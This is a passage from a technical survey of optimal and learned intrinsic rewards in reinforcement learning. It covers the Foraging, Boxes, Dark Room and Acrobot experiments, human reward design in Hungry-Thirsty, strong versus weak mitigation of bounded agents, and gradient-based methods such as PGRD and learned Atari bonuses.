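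For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the optimal reward was strongly positive for worms and strongly negative for fish, the reverse of the designer's preferences. An agent could learn to fish in that time, but wouldn't have enough time left to benefit from it. Optimism alone can't explain this reversal, and a potential-based reward couldn't produce it because it leaves the designer's ranking of policies unchanged.

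### Foraging

The third experiment used an agent whose starting table doesn't matter. The environment is a three-by-three grid in which each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the agent can see it only from that square. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

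The agent counts how often each action in each state led to each next state. It builds a model of the environment from these counts, and at every step it computes the best plan according to that model. The model wrongly treats the agent's current observation as the full state of the world, even though the corridors the agent has recently checked are also evidence of where the worm must be. Once the agent has eaten a worm at the end of one corridor, its model goes on predicting worms there.

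Singh and colleagues searched over rewards with two weighted terms. The first was 1 when the agent had just eaten and 0 otherwise. The second was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. An action it took two steps ago earns 0.5, and one it took a hundred steps ago earns 0.99. They averaged the results over 200 sampled environments:

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Worms eaten |
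|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With the fitness-based reward, the agent typically ate one worm and then got stuck, doing far worse than an agent that moved at random. With the best reward, the agent had the same faulty model but kept moving through the corridors systematically. It kept exploring for its whole life, as it had to because the worm never stayed in one place.

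The ratio of 376 between the best reward and the fitness-based one overstates the method's benefit. The baseline is unusually weak because the planning agent always takes the action that looks best and never explores at random. The random agent is a fairer comparison, and the best reward beats it by a factor of about seven. The best reward made up for much of what the agent lacked, but a short memory would have helped more. An agent that remembered which corridors it had just checked could eat a worm every eight or nine steps, or more than 1,100 in a lifetime.

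Singh and colleagues chose to reward neglected actions because they expected persistent exploration to help. The search only set the weight of that term. In Boxes, they picked the candidate values from experience with earlier rewards. The designer's knowledge therefore still enters the reward through the choice of R, the set of candidate reward functions.

### Whether the optimal reward can be worse

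Singh and colleagues note that an agent with the optimal reward can never do worse, in expected fitness, than the same agent with the fitness-based reward. This is because the optimal reward is the one in R that maximizes expected fitness, and R contains the fitness-based reward. If R did not contain it, this would not be guaranteed, because even the best reward in R could do worse than the fitness-based reward.

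The guarantee also assumes an exact search using each candidate reward's exact average fitness, which no experiment can provide. Singh and colleagues call finding the true optimum "usually intractable" and say they were looking for good rewards rather than optimal ones. Sorg likewise says that designers have to approximate. Designers estimate each candidate's fitness from a limited number of agent lifetimes and keep the candidate with the highest estimate.

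Choosing the candidate with the highest estimate favours those whose estimates are too high by chance. If all 3,240 rewards in Hungry-Thirsty were equally good and each estimate had an independent, normally distributed error, the winner's estimate would be about 3.6 standard errors too high on average. With 54,000 candidates, it would be about 4.2 too high. If the fitness-based reward were truly the best by a small margin, the search would probably choose a different reward, and the agent would do slightly worse with it. The remedy is to run the winner and the fitness-based reward again in fresh environments and keep whichever does better, but neither paper by Singh and colleagues describes such a retest.

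In 2009 they reported that all their comparisons were significant at p < 0.00001. One worthless candidate in 100,000 would pass that threshold by chance, so a search through 54,000 of them would have a fair chance of producing a false positive. But luck is a poor explanation for the main results. In Hungry-Thirsty, every reward that beat the best fitness-based reward had a positive thirst penalty, whereas lucky winners would have fallen on both sides of zero. In Foraging, the gap between 60 worms and 409 is far too large to be noise.

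The guarantee also does not account for how much work the search takes. In the constant condition of Boxes, testing each of 54,000 rewards over 200 lives of 10,000 steps would take 108 billion steps for a single setting of the learning rate and exploration rate. Bratman and colleagues later called results of this kind "weak mitigation" because such results show only that better rewards exist.

### People designing rewards for the same task

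Sutton and Barto's textbook advises designers to use the reward to communicate what they want the agent to achieve, not how to achieve it. Singh and colleagues agree with this advice for people who write rewards by hand, although their searches found rewards that included useful knowledge of how to achieve the goal. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues used Hungry-Thirsty to test how well people write rewards by hand. They also measured how far a reward that is good for one agent is good for another, a question the framework raises but the first experiments left open.

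They shortened the task to episodes of 200 steps and kept the four-number rewards. Each number could take nine values, which left 5,196 candidates after they removed rewards that were obviously wrong. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each candidate, for 2,000 episodes per agent, and ranked the rewards by the total number of steps on which the agents were not hungry. Then they changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked the rewards again.

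The rankings were almost unrelated. Booth and colleagues compared them with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, so the two rankings put only about 53 or 54 of every 100 pairs of rewards in the same order. Other changes to the discount factor gave 0.04 and 0.12, and a change in the learning rate gave 0.11. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since ten runs are too few to rank similar rewards reliably.

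The differences for particular rewards are harder to dismiss. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further runs, its average score was between about 87,000 and 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8, but only between 5,000 and 20,000 with 0.99.

Changing the whole algorithm had a similar effect. Training neural networks takes longer, so for this test Booth and colleagues used 107 rewards that people had written. They compared Q-learning, its neural-network descendant DDQN, and two methods that adjust the policy directly, PPO and A2C. Five of the six pairs had a tau between −0.08 and 0.13. PPO and A2C reached 0.25, perhaps because they work in similar ways. For both, the best of the 107 rewards was the extrinsic reward.

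One hand-written reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Booth and colleagues selected it because of this large difference and ran it 30 more times with each algorithm. The DDQN average fell to about 139,000 and the A2C average rose to about 15,000. The difference was real, but it had been almost twice as large in the first runs. A search that keeps the reward with the highest of many estimated scores overestimates that reward's score in the same way.

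Thirty volunteers from four American research universities wrote these rewards. Most were doctoral students, and all had some experience or training in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could win ten dollars for a result in the top ten. On average they tried about four rewards. All the available algorithms could learn from the extrinsic reward alone, but 97 per cent of the participants added something to it.

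Booth and colleagues counted a final reward as valid if its optimal policy scored as well on the task as the optimal policy for the extrinsic reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 when they were in opposite corners. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The resulting reward gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. Its optimal policy was to stay at the water and drink forever, because every trip to the food risked a long walk back at −1 per step. Most participants similarly ranked states by how good they seemed, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time.

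Under the optimal rewards framework, an invalid reward can still be a good one. In Fish-or-Bait, the reward that produced the highest score reversed the designer's preferences. But a search finds such rewards by measuring fitness over many lives, and it would have discarded a reward that kept the agent at the water. The participants, by contrast, had only one hour and a handful of training runs.

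Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easier layouts, 15 had overfitted. Booth and colleagues counted participants as overfitting if a reward they had tried and rejected did much better than their final choice with at least one of DDQN, PPO and A2C at standard settings. One person discarded a reward that averaged 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that averaged 1,031. "Overfitted" is a harsh word, because the task was to get the best result from an algorithm the participants chose themselves, and a reward that suits only that algorithm is a legitimate answer. The framework also defines the optimal reward for a particular agent A. Overfitting becomes a problem when someone reuses the reward to train or compare other agents.

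All of this evidence comes from one small gridworld, and Booth and colleagues say that other domains need the same study. They advise writing the reward twice, once to define the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. They also say that automated methods that first find a reward and then tune the rest of the agent may do worse than methods that search for both together.

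## Why a limited agent can do better with a reward that is not the designer's

The Foraging agent needed a reward for neglected actions because it could not remember which corridors it had checked. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) claim more generally that a reward other than the designer's helps an agent because the agent is limited, and that the kind of limit determines which reward helps. They call a limited agent *bounded*. It might plan only a few steps ahead, have a poor model of its environment or learn inefficiently from experience.

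Sorg points out in his thesis that an agent that is bad at maximising the extrinsic return will generally be bad at maximising other returns too. So a substitute reward helps only if the agent's flawed attempt to maximise it scores well on the extrinsic reward.

### Six types of agent

Sorg and colleagues divide the design of an agent into its reward and everything else, which they call its parameters. These include the learning rate, the planning depth and the choice of algorithm. A designer can use familiar parameters, search for the best ones the computer can run, or imagine having no limits at all. Each option can go with the extrinsic reward or with the best reward from some set, which gives six types of agent:

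| | Parameters the designer favours | Best parameters within the limits | Best parameters without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic reward | A | B | C |
| Best reward in the set | D | E | F |

A is the conventional agent, and E is the best that a real designer could hope to build. Performance is always measured by expected extrinsic return. If the set of rewards includes the extrinsic one, each step to the right or down the table gives the designer more options, so performance can't fall. Therefore A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F and B ≤ E. The definitions don't determine whether B or D is higher, and so whether a designer gains more by tuning the parameters or the reward.

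Sorg and colleagues conjecture that E is strictly better than B in many environments, which is what they mean by saying that rewards *mitigate* an agent's limits. They also conjecture that a different reward brings no gain once the agent is unbounded, so C and F perform equally well. (The 2010 paper prints this pair as E and F, but its reasoning is about C and F.) Sorg states the equality as a fact in his thesis, and it seems to follow from the definitions. The unlimited set contains every possible rule for choosing actions from past experience, so it contains the best rule whichever reward is used. If so, E can't be better than C either.

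Finding the best parameters is usually intractable, so the experiments compare A with an approximation of D. A gain from A to D does not prove that E beats B, because better parameters might have produced the same gain. Sorg answers in his thesis that a single choice of parameters is a limited set with one member. This is correct, but each result is then only as interesting as the parameters chosen for it.

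### Planning depth

To isolate the effect of a short planning horizon, Sorg and colleagues returned to the three corridors of Foraging and let the agent see the worm at all times. An agent with planning depth d uses a learned model to compare plans of d steps, and takes the first action of the best one. In the worst case, a plan must be eight steps long to include the reward for eating. If an agent plans less deeply and is too far from the worm, all its plans are worth zero and it moves at random. The candidate rewards again combined a term for eating with a term for actions not taken recently, which could lead the agent to search systematically until the worm came within range.

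They searched for the best weights separately at each depth from 0 to 9, using runs of 10,000 steps. They then tested the best weights and the extrinsic reward in runs of 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials. Testing again guards against the bias of keeping the highest of many noisy estimates.

At planning depth 0, the agent ignores its reward and acts randomly, so no reward could help. At depths 8 and 9, it already acts optimally with the extrinsic reward. At depths between these extremes, the best reward improved performance greatly. In some cases, an agent with that reward did at least as well as one that had the extrinsic reward and planned two steps further. With five actions, planning two more steps multiplies the number of action sequences by 25. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern for other limits on agents, with the largest gain between the extremes.

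### Faulty models

Deeper planning does not help an agent whose model is wrong. In three further experiments, the agents planned without a depth limit but could not represent their environments correctly. One experiment used the original Foraging task, where the agent sees the worm only when they are on the same square. Sorg and colleagues compared this agent with one that tracks which squares it has checked since its last meal.

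The Dark Room is a small grid in which the worm appears alternately in the top-right and bottom-right corners. The two middle squares form a dark room, and the agent's location sensor gives the same reading in both. With the extrinsic reward, the agent repeatedly entered and left the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. In the Windy environment, a fan blows away from the worm, and an agent standing in front of the fan fails to move as intended 95 per cent of the time. The model can't represent the wind because it treats the agent's next location as independent of the worm's location. As a result, the agent tried to push through the wind when walking round would have been quicker.

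For these two environments, the candidate rewards had three weighted terms, one for eating, one for places where the model had recently been wrong, and one for rarely tried actions. The second term had to distinguish a wrong model from a correct model of a random event. If the model correctly gives a move a 0.9 chance of success, each success counts as an error of 0.1 and each failure as an error of −0.9, and these average to zero because 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If the model is wrong, the errors need not cancel, so Sorg and colleagues squared a running average of the errors. But every model is wrong at the start, and an agent that avoided all errors would never learn a correct one. The third term therefore encouraged exploration and faded as the agent gained experience.

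In the Dark Room, the best weights were 0.267 for eating, −0.963 for model error and 0.047 for rarely tried actions. The weights for Windy were similar. The results, in worms eaten per step, were:

| Reward or agent | Hidden food | Dark Room | Windy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour | 0.0060 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Extrinsic reward | 0.0000086 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best reward found | 0.0745 | 0.0895 | 0.0806 |
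| Best reward from the other environment | – | 0.0896 | 0.0782 |
| Rounded weights (0.25, −1, 0.05) | – | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Reference agent | 0.1153 | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

With hidden food, the agent with the extrinsic reward ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps. With the best reward, it achieved 65 per cent of what the agent with a memory did. In the other two environments it came within 3 per cent of the reference agent, but that agent is only the best of those that avoid the difficult squares. Sorg says that a truly unbounded agent would probably walk through the dark room, so the real gap there is larger.

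Each environment's weights also worked well in the other, and a single set of rounded weights worked in both, which suggests that the precise values are not critical. Sorg and colleagues call this a small, preliminary illustration. The layout, task and agent are the same in both environments.

### Acrobot

The remaining experiment used Acrobot, a standard problem that Sorg and colleagues had not built themselves. Acrobot is a simulated arm with two links, and the agent must swing the arm's tip above a line by applying torque at the elbow. The designer counts the steps the agent needs to complete 50 episodes. The agent is a Q-learner that approximates its table by dividing each joint's angle and speed into k bins. Coarse bins let it generalise from less experience, but fine bins make its estimates more accurate, so the best k is unclear.

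The candidate rewards combined a constant with the height of the tip, measured on a scale from −1 to 1 with the goal at 0.5. The best reward was approximately the height minus 0.1 at every resolution k. It improved performance except at k = 2, where the approximation was too crude to use the height. From many starting resolutions, changing the reward improved performance more than changing the resolution did.

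The winning reward is strange as a goal. It is positive whenever the height is above 0.1, the agent does not discount, and reaching the line ends the episode, so an agent that could keep the tip between 0.1 and 0.5 would collect reward forever by not finishing. The Q-learner evidently did not learn to do this within 50 episodes. A stronger learner might, and the reward would then be a bad one for it.

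### Why potential-based shaping is not enough

Potential-based shaping could not have produced the gains with hidden food, in the Dark Room or in Windy. Those agents plan without a depth limit, so they follow the policy that is optimal according to their model. The proof that shaping preserves optimal policies holds for any transition probabilities, including the wrong ones that an agent has learned. Adding a potential would therefore not change the Dark Room agent's policy, and the agent would keep walking in and out of the room. It needs a reward that makes the detour look best, even though the detour is probably not optimal for the extrinsic reward.

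Shaping can do more for an agent with a short horizon, because the potential of the last state in each plan still affects its choice. Sorg shows that the potential is then equivalent to a score for that last state, much like a chess program's evaluation of a position. If the short horizon is the agent's only flaw and the potential equals the optimal value function, this score accounts exactly for the expected reward beyond the horizon, so the agent acts optimally. The planning-depth experiment therefore doesn't show that a designer needs anything beyond shaping. The recency reward was useful there because it required no knowledge of the optimal values.

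With a potential, two plans get the same score if they start and end in the same states and earn the same extrinsic reward along the way. A general reward can score them differently because it can depend on what happens in between. Sorg argues that this matters for planners such as UCT, which samples possible futures instead of examining them all. Sampling introduces errors throughout a plan, and a score for the last state is poorly suited to correcting them.

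### Evolved preferences

Economists had already made a similar argument about people. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) offer an answer to why people value anything besides successful descendants. Barto took this question from them. Sorg names their paper as an influence and describes his own claim as its computational analogue.

In their model, an individual can accept or reject an option, such as a meal that is risky to obtain. The chance of success, meaning survival and reproduction, is p after accepting and q after rejecting. The individual receives a noisy signal of each chance and must use the same rule to turn both signals into estimates. Let δ be the estimate of p minus the estimate of q. Success has a utility of 1, and evolution can attach a further utility y to accepting, which amounts to a taste for the food. The individual accepts if y + δ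 > 0. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best taste satisfies

E[ p − q | δ = −y ] = 0

The individual should be indifferent exactly when the two options are equally good on average. If the estimates are already correct at the point where the individual thinks the options are equal, the best y is zero and a taste for food adds nothing.

In one of their examples, q is always 1/3, but the signal about it is pure noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The value of p is also spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the individual observes it exactly. Taking both signals at face value, the individual overrates the prospects after rejecting and rejects too often. The best taste, y = 1/3, raises the overall chance of success from 50 to about 52.5 per cent. An individual who knew q would reach 55.6 per cent, so the taste recovers a little under half of the loss from the bad information.

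Samuelson and Swinkels think it would be much harder for evolution to improve the individual's beliefs instead. Selection can easily favour people who like carrots slightly more, but building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take vastly more trial and error.

They use the same reasoning to explain why many people fear snakes even when told that a particular one is harmless, while few people fear mushrooms. Suppose a swamp with poisonous snakes kills one visitor in a thousand and the others notice nothing. A poisonous mushroom kills two eaters in a thousand and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is more dangerous, but nearly everyone who misjudges it finds out and stops eating it. Someone who misjudges the swamp gets no warning, so a fear that resists evidence is more valuable there. This is a simplified model and not evidence about how human fears evolved. But it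 supports the same conclusion as the gridworlds, with a limit on beliefs instead of limits on planning and memory.

### The cost of finding the reward

The comparisons so far have not counted the computation needed to search for a reward. Bratman and colleagues say that a reward *weakly mitigates* an agent's limits if the agent earns a higher expected extrinsic return with it than with the extrinsic reward. Even when a reward meets this condition, the designer might do better to use the search's computation for deeper planning instead.

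*Strong mitigation* includes the cost. Let A(θ) be an agent with parameters θ, let C be a component that searches for rewards while the agent runs, and let τ be the available computation. U is the expected extrinsic reward per step, averaged over the whole run. Strong mitigation holds if

max U(C + A(θ)) > max U(A(θ))

where each side considers only the parameters that keep its total cost within τ. The agent on the left has to pay for C, usually by planning less.

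Bratman and colleagues call C the *critic-agent* and A the *actor-agent*. At each step, the critic-agent receives the latest observation, the actor-agent's internal state and the extrinsic reward, then selects a reward function. The actor-agent plans with that function and acts in the environment. Both are reinforcement learners, but the critic-agent's actions are reward functions and it learns from the extrinsic reward.

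Researchers have tried several kinds of critic-agent for setting the reward. A *bandit* critic treats each candidate reward as a slot machine with an unknown payout, and has to keep each one in place for a while because its effects take time to appear. A Q-learning critic chooses a reward according to the current situation. A gradient-based critic adjusts the reward's weights continuously.

The measure of cost was processor time per decision:

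| Task and planner | When the nested agent did better |
|---|---|
| Small foraging grid, depth-limited planning | Below about 0.22 milliseconds |
| Larger foraging grid, UCT, correct model supplied | Below about 8 milliseconds |
| Grid with dark rooms, UCT, wrong model supplied | Below about 2 milliseconds, with the gradient critic |
| Both of these grids, UCT, model learned | At every setting tested |
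| Taxi, correct model supplied | Below about 4 milliseconds, with the Q-learning critic |

With more time than this, the conventional agent was the better choice. On the small foraging grid, it acted optimally once it could plan eleven steps ahead, so a critic would have used computation without improving its behavior.

In the taxi task, the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination. The critic chose among 36 rewards, most of them for being at a particular location or for having the passenger at one, so in effect it was choosing subgoals. The bandit critic did poorly because it looked for a single reward to use throughout, and none of the 36 was very useful in every situation. The Q-learning critic also did poorly when the actor-agent had to learn its model, perhaps because the actor-agent's behaviour kept changing while the critic was learning about it.

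The largest test was the board game Othello, on six-by-six and eight-by-eight boards. The agents used UCT and played 30,000 games per trial against a fixed UCT opponent. A win earned an extrinsic reward of 1, a draw earned half as much, and a loss earned nothing. The gradient critic learned a weight for each square, and the actor-agent's reward depended on which player held each square. At the most demanding setting, the critic nearly doubled the time per decision. Even so, nested agents that planned less scored higher than conventional agents that used the same processor time.

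The Othello result is the most persuasive, since the game was not designed to suit the method, but the baseline is weak. An eight-by-eight game can last 60 moves and the agents looked at most 25 ahead, so in the opening the conventional agent had no wins or losses to compare. Any sensible way of scoring an unfinished game might have helped it. The learned weights may also suit that one opponent. Processor time also leaves out the work of choosing the reward features and the critic's learning rate.

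### When the agent changes

A reward that works by compensating for an agent's limits is optimal only for that agent. Booth and colleagues found that changing the discount factor was enough to scramble the ranking of rewards in Hungry-Thirsty. Sorg found a more orderly effect in Fish-or-Bait, where the more often the agent acted at random, the longer its lifetime had to be before the best reward favoured fish over worms. An agent that acts at random more often is more likely to eat the worm it is carrying to the fish, so fishing is harder for it to learn.

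A better agent can make an optimised reward useless or even harmful. When food was hidden, the best reward put far more weight on neglected actions than on eating. An agent that remembered where it had looked would not need the term for neglected actions, which would probably draw it away from worms it could otherwise reach directly. Faster computers can also make a special reward unnecessary, as on the small foraging grid when the agent can plan eleven steps ahead in the time that five used to take.

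Some rewards should remain useful for longer than others as agents improve. The penalty for model error in the Dark Room depends on the agent's own mistakes, so if a new agent could model the room correctly, the penalty would shrink towards zero and the agent could start walking through. The bonus for neglected actions stays at full strength however good the agent becomes. A critic-agent could in principle lower the bonus as the actor-agent improved, although the taxi result with a learned model suggests that a critic can struggle when the agent it guides keeps changing.

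## Learning the intrinsic reward by gradient ascent, 2010 to 2018

Singh and colleagues could test 54,000 rewards in Boxes because each reward contained only a handful of numbers. With ten possible values per number, an exhaustive search must test 10,000 candidates for four numbers and ten billion for ten, so it can't be used for a reward computed by a neural network. Gradient ascent works on one candidate at a time. It estimates how a small change in each number would affect the extrinsic return, then changes all the numbers slightly in the direction that raises it. This requires the derivative of the agent's behaviour with respect to its reward, which exhaustive search doesn't need. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) derived it for agents that plan.

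### Policy gradient for reward design

A planner with a fixed model and depth converts a reward function into behaviour by a fixed procedure. The reward function's parameters therefore determine the agent's policy, as the weights of a neural network might, and a policy-gradient method can adjust them. Sorg and colleagues' algorithm, Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), changes the reward function while the agent is acting, within a single lifetime, so the designer doesn't have to restart the agent for each candidate reward function.

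The reward is a weighted sum of features,

R(o, a) = η · φ(o, a)

where o is the agent's current observation, a is an action, φ(o, a) is a list of features and η is the list of weights. One feature might record whether the agent has just eaten, and another how long ago it last visited a square.

At each time step the agent first plans d steps ahead. Its model gives T(o′ | o, a), the probability of observing o′ after taking action a, and the agent computes a score for each action:

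Qᵈ(o, a) = R(o, a) + γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) maxᵦ Qᵈ⁻¹(o′, b)

The sum runs over the possible next observations, and the recursion ends at Q⁰ = R. The agent then picks an action at random, with probabilities that favour high scores:

μ(a | o) = exp(τQᵈ(o, a)) / Σᵦ exp(τQᵈ(o, b))

This rule is called a softmax, and a larger τ makes the agent choose the best-scoring action more often. With a softmax, the action probabilities change gradually with η. If the agent always took the best-scoring action, a small change in η would usually have no effect on its behaviour and would occasionally switch it abruptly, so there would be no useful gradient.

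Next, PGRD works out how the scores depend on the weights. Let b∗ be the action that the plan would take at o′. The gradient of the score is

∇Qᵈ(o, a) = φ(o, a) + γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) ∇Qᵈ⁻¹(o′, b∗)

and it starts from ∇Q⁰ = φ. This recursion has the same form as planning itself, with features in place of rewards, so the agent can do both calculations in one pass. The result is the discounted total of each feature that the agent expects to meet if it takes action a and then follows its plan. For the softmax, the gradient of the log-probability is then

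∇ log μ(a | o) = τ [ ∇Qᵈ(o, a) − Σᵦ μ(b | o) ∇Qᵈ(o, b) ]

(The paper's formula omits the probabilities μ(b | o), apparently by mistake.) Increasing a weight makes an action more likely if the planned route after that action has more of the weight's feature than the average route.

Finally, PGRD updates a running record of these gradients, called an eligibility trace, and uses it to change the weights:

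z ← κz + ∇ log μ(a | o)

η ← η + αrz

Here r is the extrinsic reward just received, α is the step size, and κ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly earlier choices fade from the trace. The agent plans with the learned reward, but only the extrinsic reward changes the weights.

Suppose an agent in a corridor can go left or right and plans two moves ahead. It has a single feature, 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since it last visited a square. The feature's weight is zero, so both directions score zero and the agent chooses each with probability 0.5. On the left are squares it visited 2 and 4 steps ago, with features of 0.5 and 0.75. On the right are squares it visited 10 and 20 steps ago, with features of 0.9 and 0.95. With γ = 0.95, the gradient of the score is 1.21 for left and 1.80 for right. If the agent goes right and τ is 1, the trace rises by 1.80 minus the average of 1.51, or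 about 0.295. With κ = 0.9, about 0.19 of that is left after four more steps. If the agent then eats a worm worth 1, this choice adds 0.19α to the weight on neglected squares. If it had gone left before finding the worm, the choice would have subtracted 0.19α. Over many worms, the weight rises if visiting neglected squares tends to lead to food.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Sorg and colleagues prove that the weights converge, with probability 1, to a set of stable equilibrium points, where the estimated gradient of the extrinsic return balances a small penalty on large weights. An equilibrium is typically a local optimum, so no small change to the reward would help the agent, although a very different reward might be much better. An exhaustive search over the same rewards would not get stuck at a local optimum.

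The proof assumes a fixed model, step sizes that shrink at a suitable pace, and a long-run return that doesn't depend on where the agent starts. It also covers only the gradient that the trace estimates, which is close to the true gradient when κ is close to 1. Sorg and colleagues' experiments used a constant step size, set the penalty to zero, and clipped the weights to between −1 and 1. In two of the four experiments, the agent also learned its model as it went. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to the experiments, as is fairly common in this field, so the evidence that PGRD works in practice has to come from their results.

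### Rewards that encode policies

If the planning depth is zero, the agent's score for an action is simply the reward for that action. PGRD is then the same as an older policy-gradient method called OLPOMDP, and the "reward" is a list of the agent's preferences among actions. One might expect a deeper planner to be more restricted, since its behaviour has to be a sensible way of pursuing some reward according to its model. Sorg and colleagues prove that it isn't. Take any table of scores C(o, a), and let the reward be

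R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) maxᵦ C(o′, b)

The formula is the equation that defines optimal values, solved for the reward, so a planner with unlimited depth that uses this reward computes exactly the scores C. Any softmax policy corresponds to some table of scores, so a reward with a separate entry for every observation and action can be set to produce any such policy.

For example, a designer could mark one approved move on each square of the nine-square floor and give it a score of 10, with 9 for every other move. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot never stops moving. Every move leads to a square where the best score is 10, so the formula subtracts 0.9 × 10 = 9 from each score. The reward is therefore 1 for an approved move and 0 for any other. A robot that plans with this reward will strongly prefer the approved moves, even if its model is completely wrong about where they lead, because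 every square it could reach offers the same future reward. The reward doesn't refer to the dock, so the robot would follow the approved moves even if they led it in circles.

Sorg and colleagues conclude that a good reward can overcome an arbitrarily poor model. But such a reward may just encode a policy, in which case the designer gains little from having a planner. The reward table has as many entries as a table of action preferences, so there is no obvious reason it should be easier to learn.

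The theorem also limits what anyone can infer by inspecting a learned reward. The gradient adjusts each weight according to its effect on the extrinsic return, whether or not the resulting reward describes a recognisable goal. A high reward for turning left on some square could mean that something useful is on the left. It could equally be there just to make the agent turn left, or to correct an error in the agent's model. This is less of a problem with compact rewards, because a few weights shared across all squares can't specify a separate move for each one.

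### Foraging with a reward that changes

The main tests used the three corridors of Foraging, where each move had a one-in-ten chance of going in a random direction. The agent started with the extrinsic reward of 1 per worm, saw the worm at all times, and learned its model from experience. Sorg and colleagues compared PGRD with the same agent using a fixed reward. They tried planning depths from 0 to 6 and averaged results over 130 trials of 5,000 steps. They chose the best step size and trace decay at each depth.

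They used two kinds of reward. The first was a full table of 135 entries, one for each combination of nine squares, three worm positions and five actions. The second had four weights, for eating, a constant, squares not visited recently, and actions not taken recently on the current square.

At depth 6, the food was always within the agent's planning range, and changing the reward did not help. At every smaller depth, PGRD did significantly better than the fixed reward. With the full table, agents at all depths approached the best possible return, as the theorem allows. With the four weights, agents that planned fewer than three steps ahead settled below it, and at depth 0 the method did poorly. But agents that planned three to five steps ahead reached the best return sooner with four weights than with 135.

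In a second experiment, Sorg and colleagues gave the agent a fixed model that left out the walls between the corridors. With the full table, agents at every depth eventually reached the best return, but learning took more than ten times as long. Deeper planners learned more slowly, and the depth-0 agent, which ignored the model, learned fastest. This supports the less encouraging reading of the theorem, that a flexible reward can cancel out a bad model but the agent would have learned faster without the model.

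In a third experiment, Sorg and colleagues hid the worm, as in the original Foraging task, and gave the agent the four-weight reward. Planning made performance worse than acting without a plan when the extrinsic reward was fixed, but it helped with PGRD, which significantly improved performance at all depths above 0. The model represented the walls correctly but not the worm, which probably explains why it was useful once the reward kept the agent moving. In Acrobot, a two-link arm task, PGRD also improved an agent that planned six steps ahead, and that agent did better than depth-0 PGRD.

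### A neural-network reward for Atari games

All these rewards were weighted sums of hand-chosen features. In *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016) replaced the features with a neural network that computed a bonus for each action from the last four screen images of an Atari game. The agent added the bonus to the change in the game's score and planned with UCT, which sampled possible futures using the game emulator as a perfect model. UCT rates an action by averaging the discounted rewards over the sampled futures that begin with it, so the derivative of the rating with respect to any one reward is easy to compute.

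In the original PGRD, noisy gradient estimates could make the network's weights diverge. Guo and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the running average of the extrinsic reward before each update, a baseline borrowed from ordinary policy-gradient methods. They trained the bonus on each game for up to 5,000 plays or a million steps, then held it constant for 20 test plays.

The bonus improved scores significantly in 18 of 25 games, and by a factor of more than ten in four of them. Computing it raised the time per decision from 200 to 300 milliseconds, so Guo and colleagues compared it with two versions of UCT that took slightly longer than that, one that searched twice as far ahead and one that sampled twice as many futures. The learned bonus outscored both in 15 of the 18 games. In Q\*Bert it averaged 47,599 points, against 2,706 for ordinary UCT and 6,444 for the deeper search. In Asterix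 the deeper search scored higher, with 99,728 points against 60,353 for the learned bonus.

This comparison includes the time to use the bonus but not the time to learn it. At 300 milliseconds per decision, a million training steps would take about 83 hours per game. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often someone wants to play the game afterwards.

Some of the learned bonuses are easy to understand. In Q\*Bert, the character jumps around a pyramid, and if it jumps off the edge, it falls for many steps with no change in score before it loses a life. At the edge, the learned bonus was negative for the fatal jump and positive for the other moves, so the agent got a signal about the fall while it could still avoid it. Ms. Pac-Man bonuses similarly discouraged moves toward an enemy. In these examples, the learned reward seems to signal delayed consequences early rather than encode an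 arbitrary policy, which a flexible reward could also do.

### Agents that learn from the reward

The agents of Sorg and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues plan directly from the current reward, so the next plan fully reflects any change in it. In an agent that learns, past rewards have shaped the policy over thousands of updates, and a change in the reward affects only later updates. Finding the reward's effect on such an agent requires differentiating through its updates. The resulting derivative of the extrinsic return with respect to the intrinsic reward's parameters is called a meta-gradient.

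Dabney and Barto (2010) used gradient ascent to learn an intrinsic reward in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, published in the same year as PGRD. Their method was for problems small enough to store the reward and Q-values in tables. The agent used SARSA, which is like Q-learning but averages over the next actions its policy might take instead of assuming the best one. After each lifetime, they applied the chain rule backwards through every update, from last to first, to calculate how each entry in the reward table affected fitness through all later changes to the Q-table and the policy. They then adjusted the reward and ran another lifetime.

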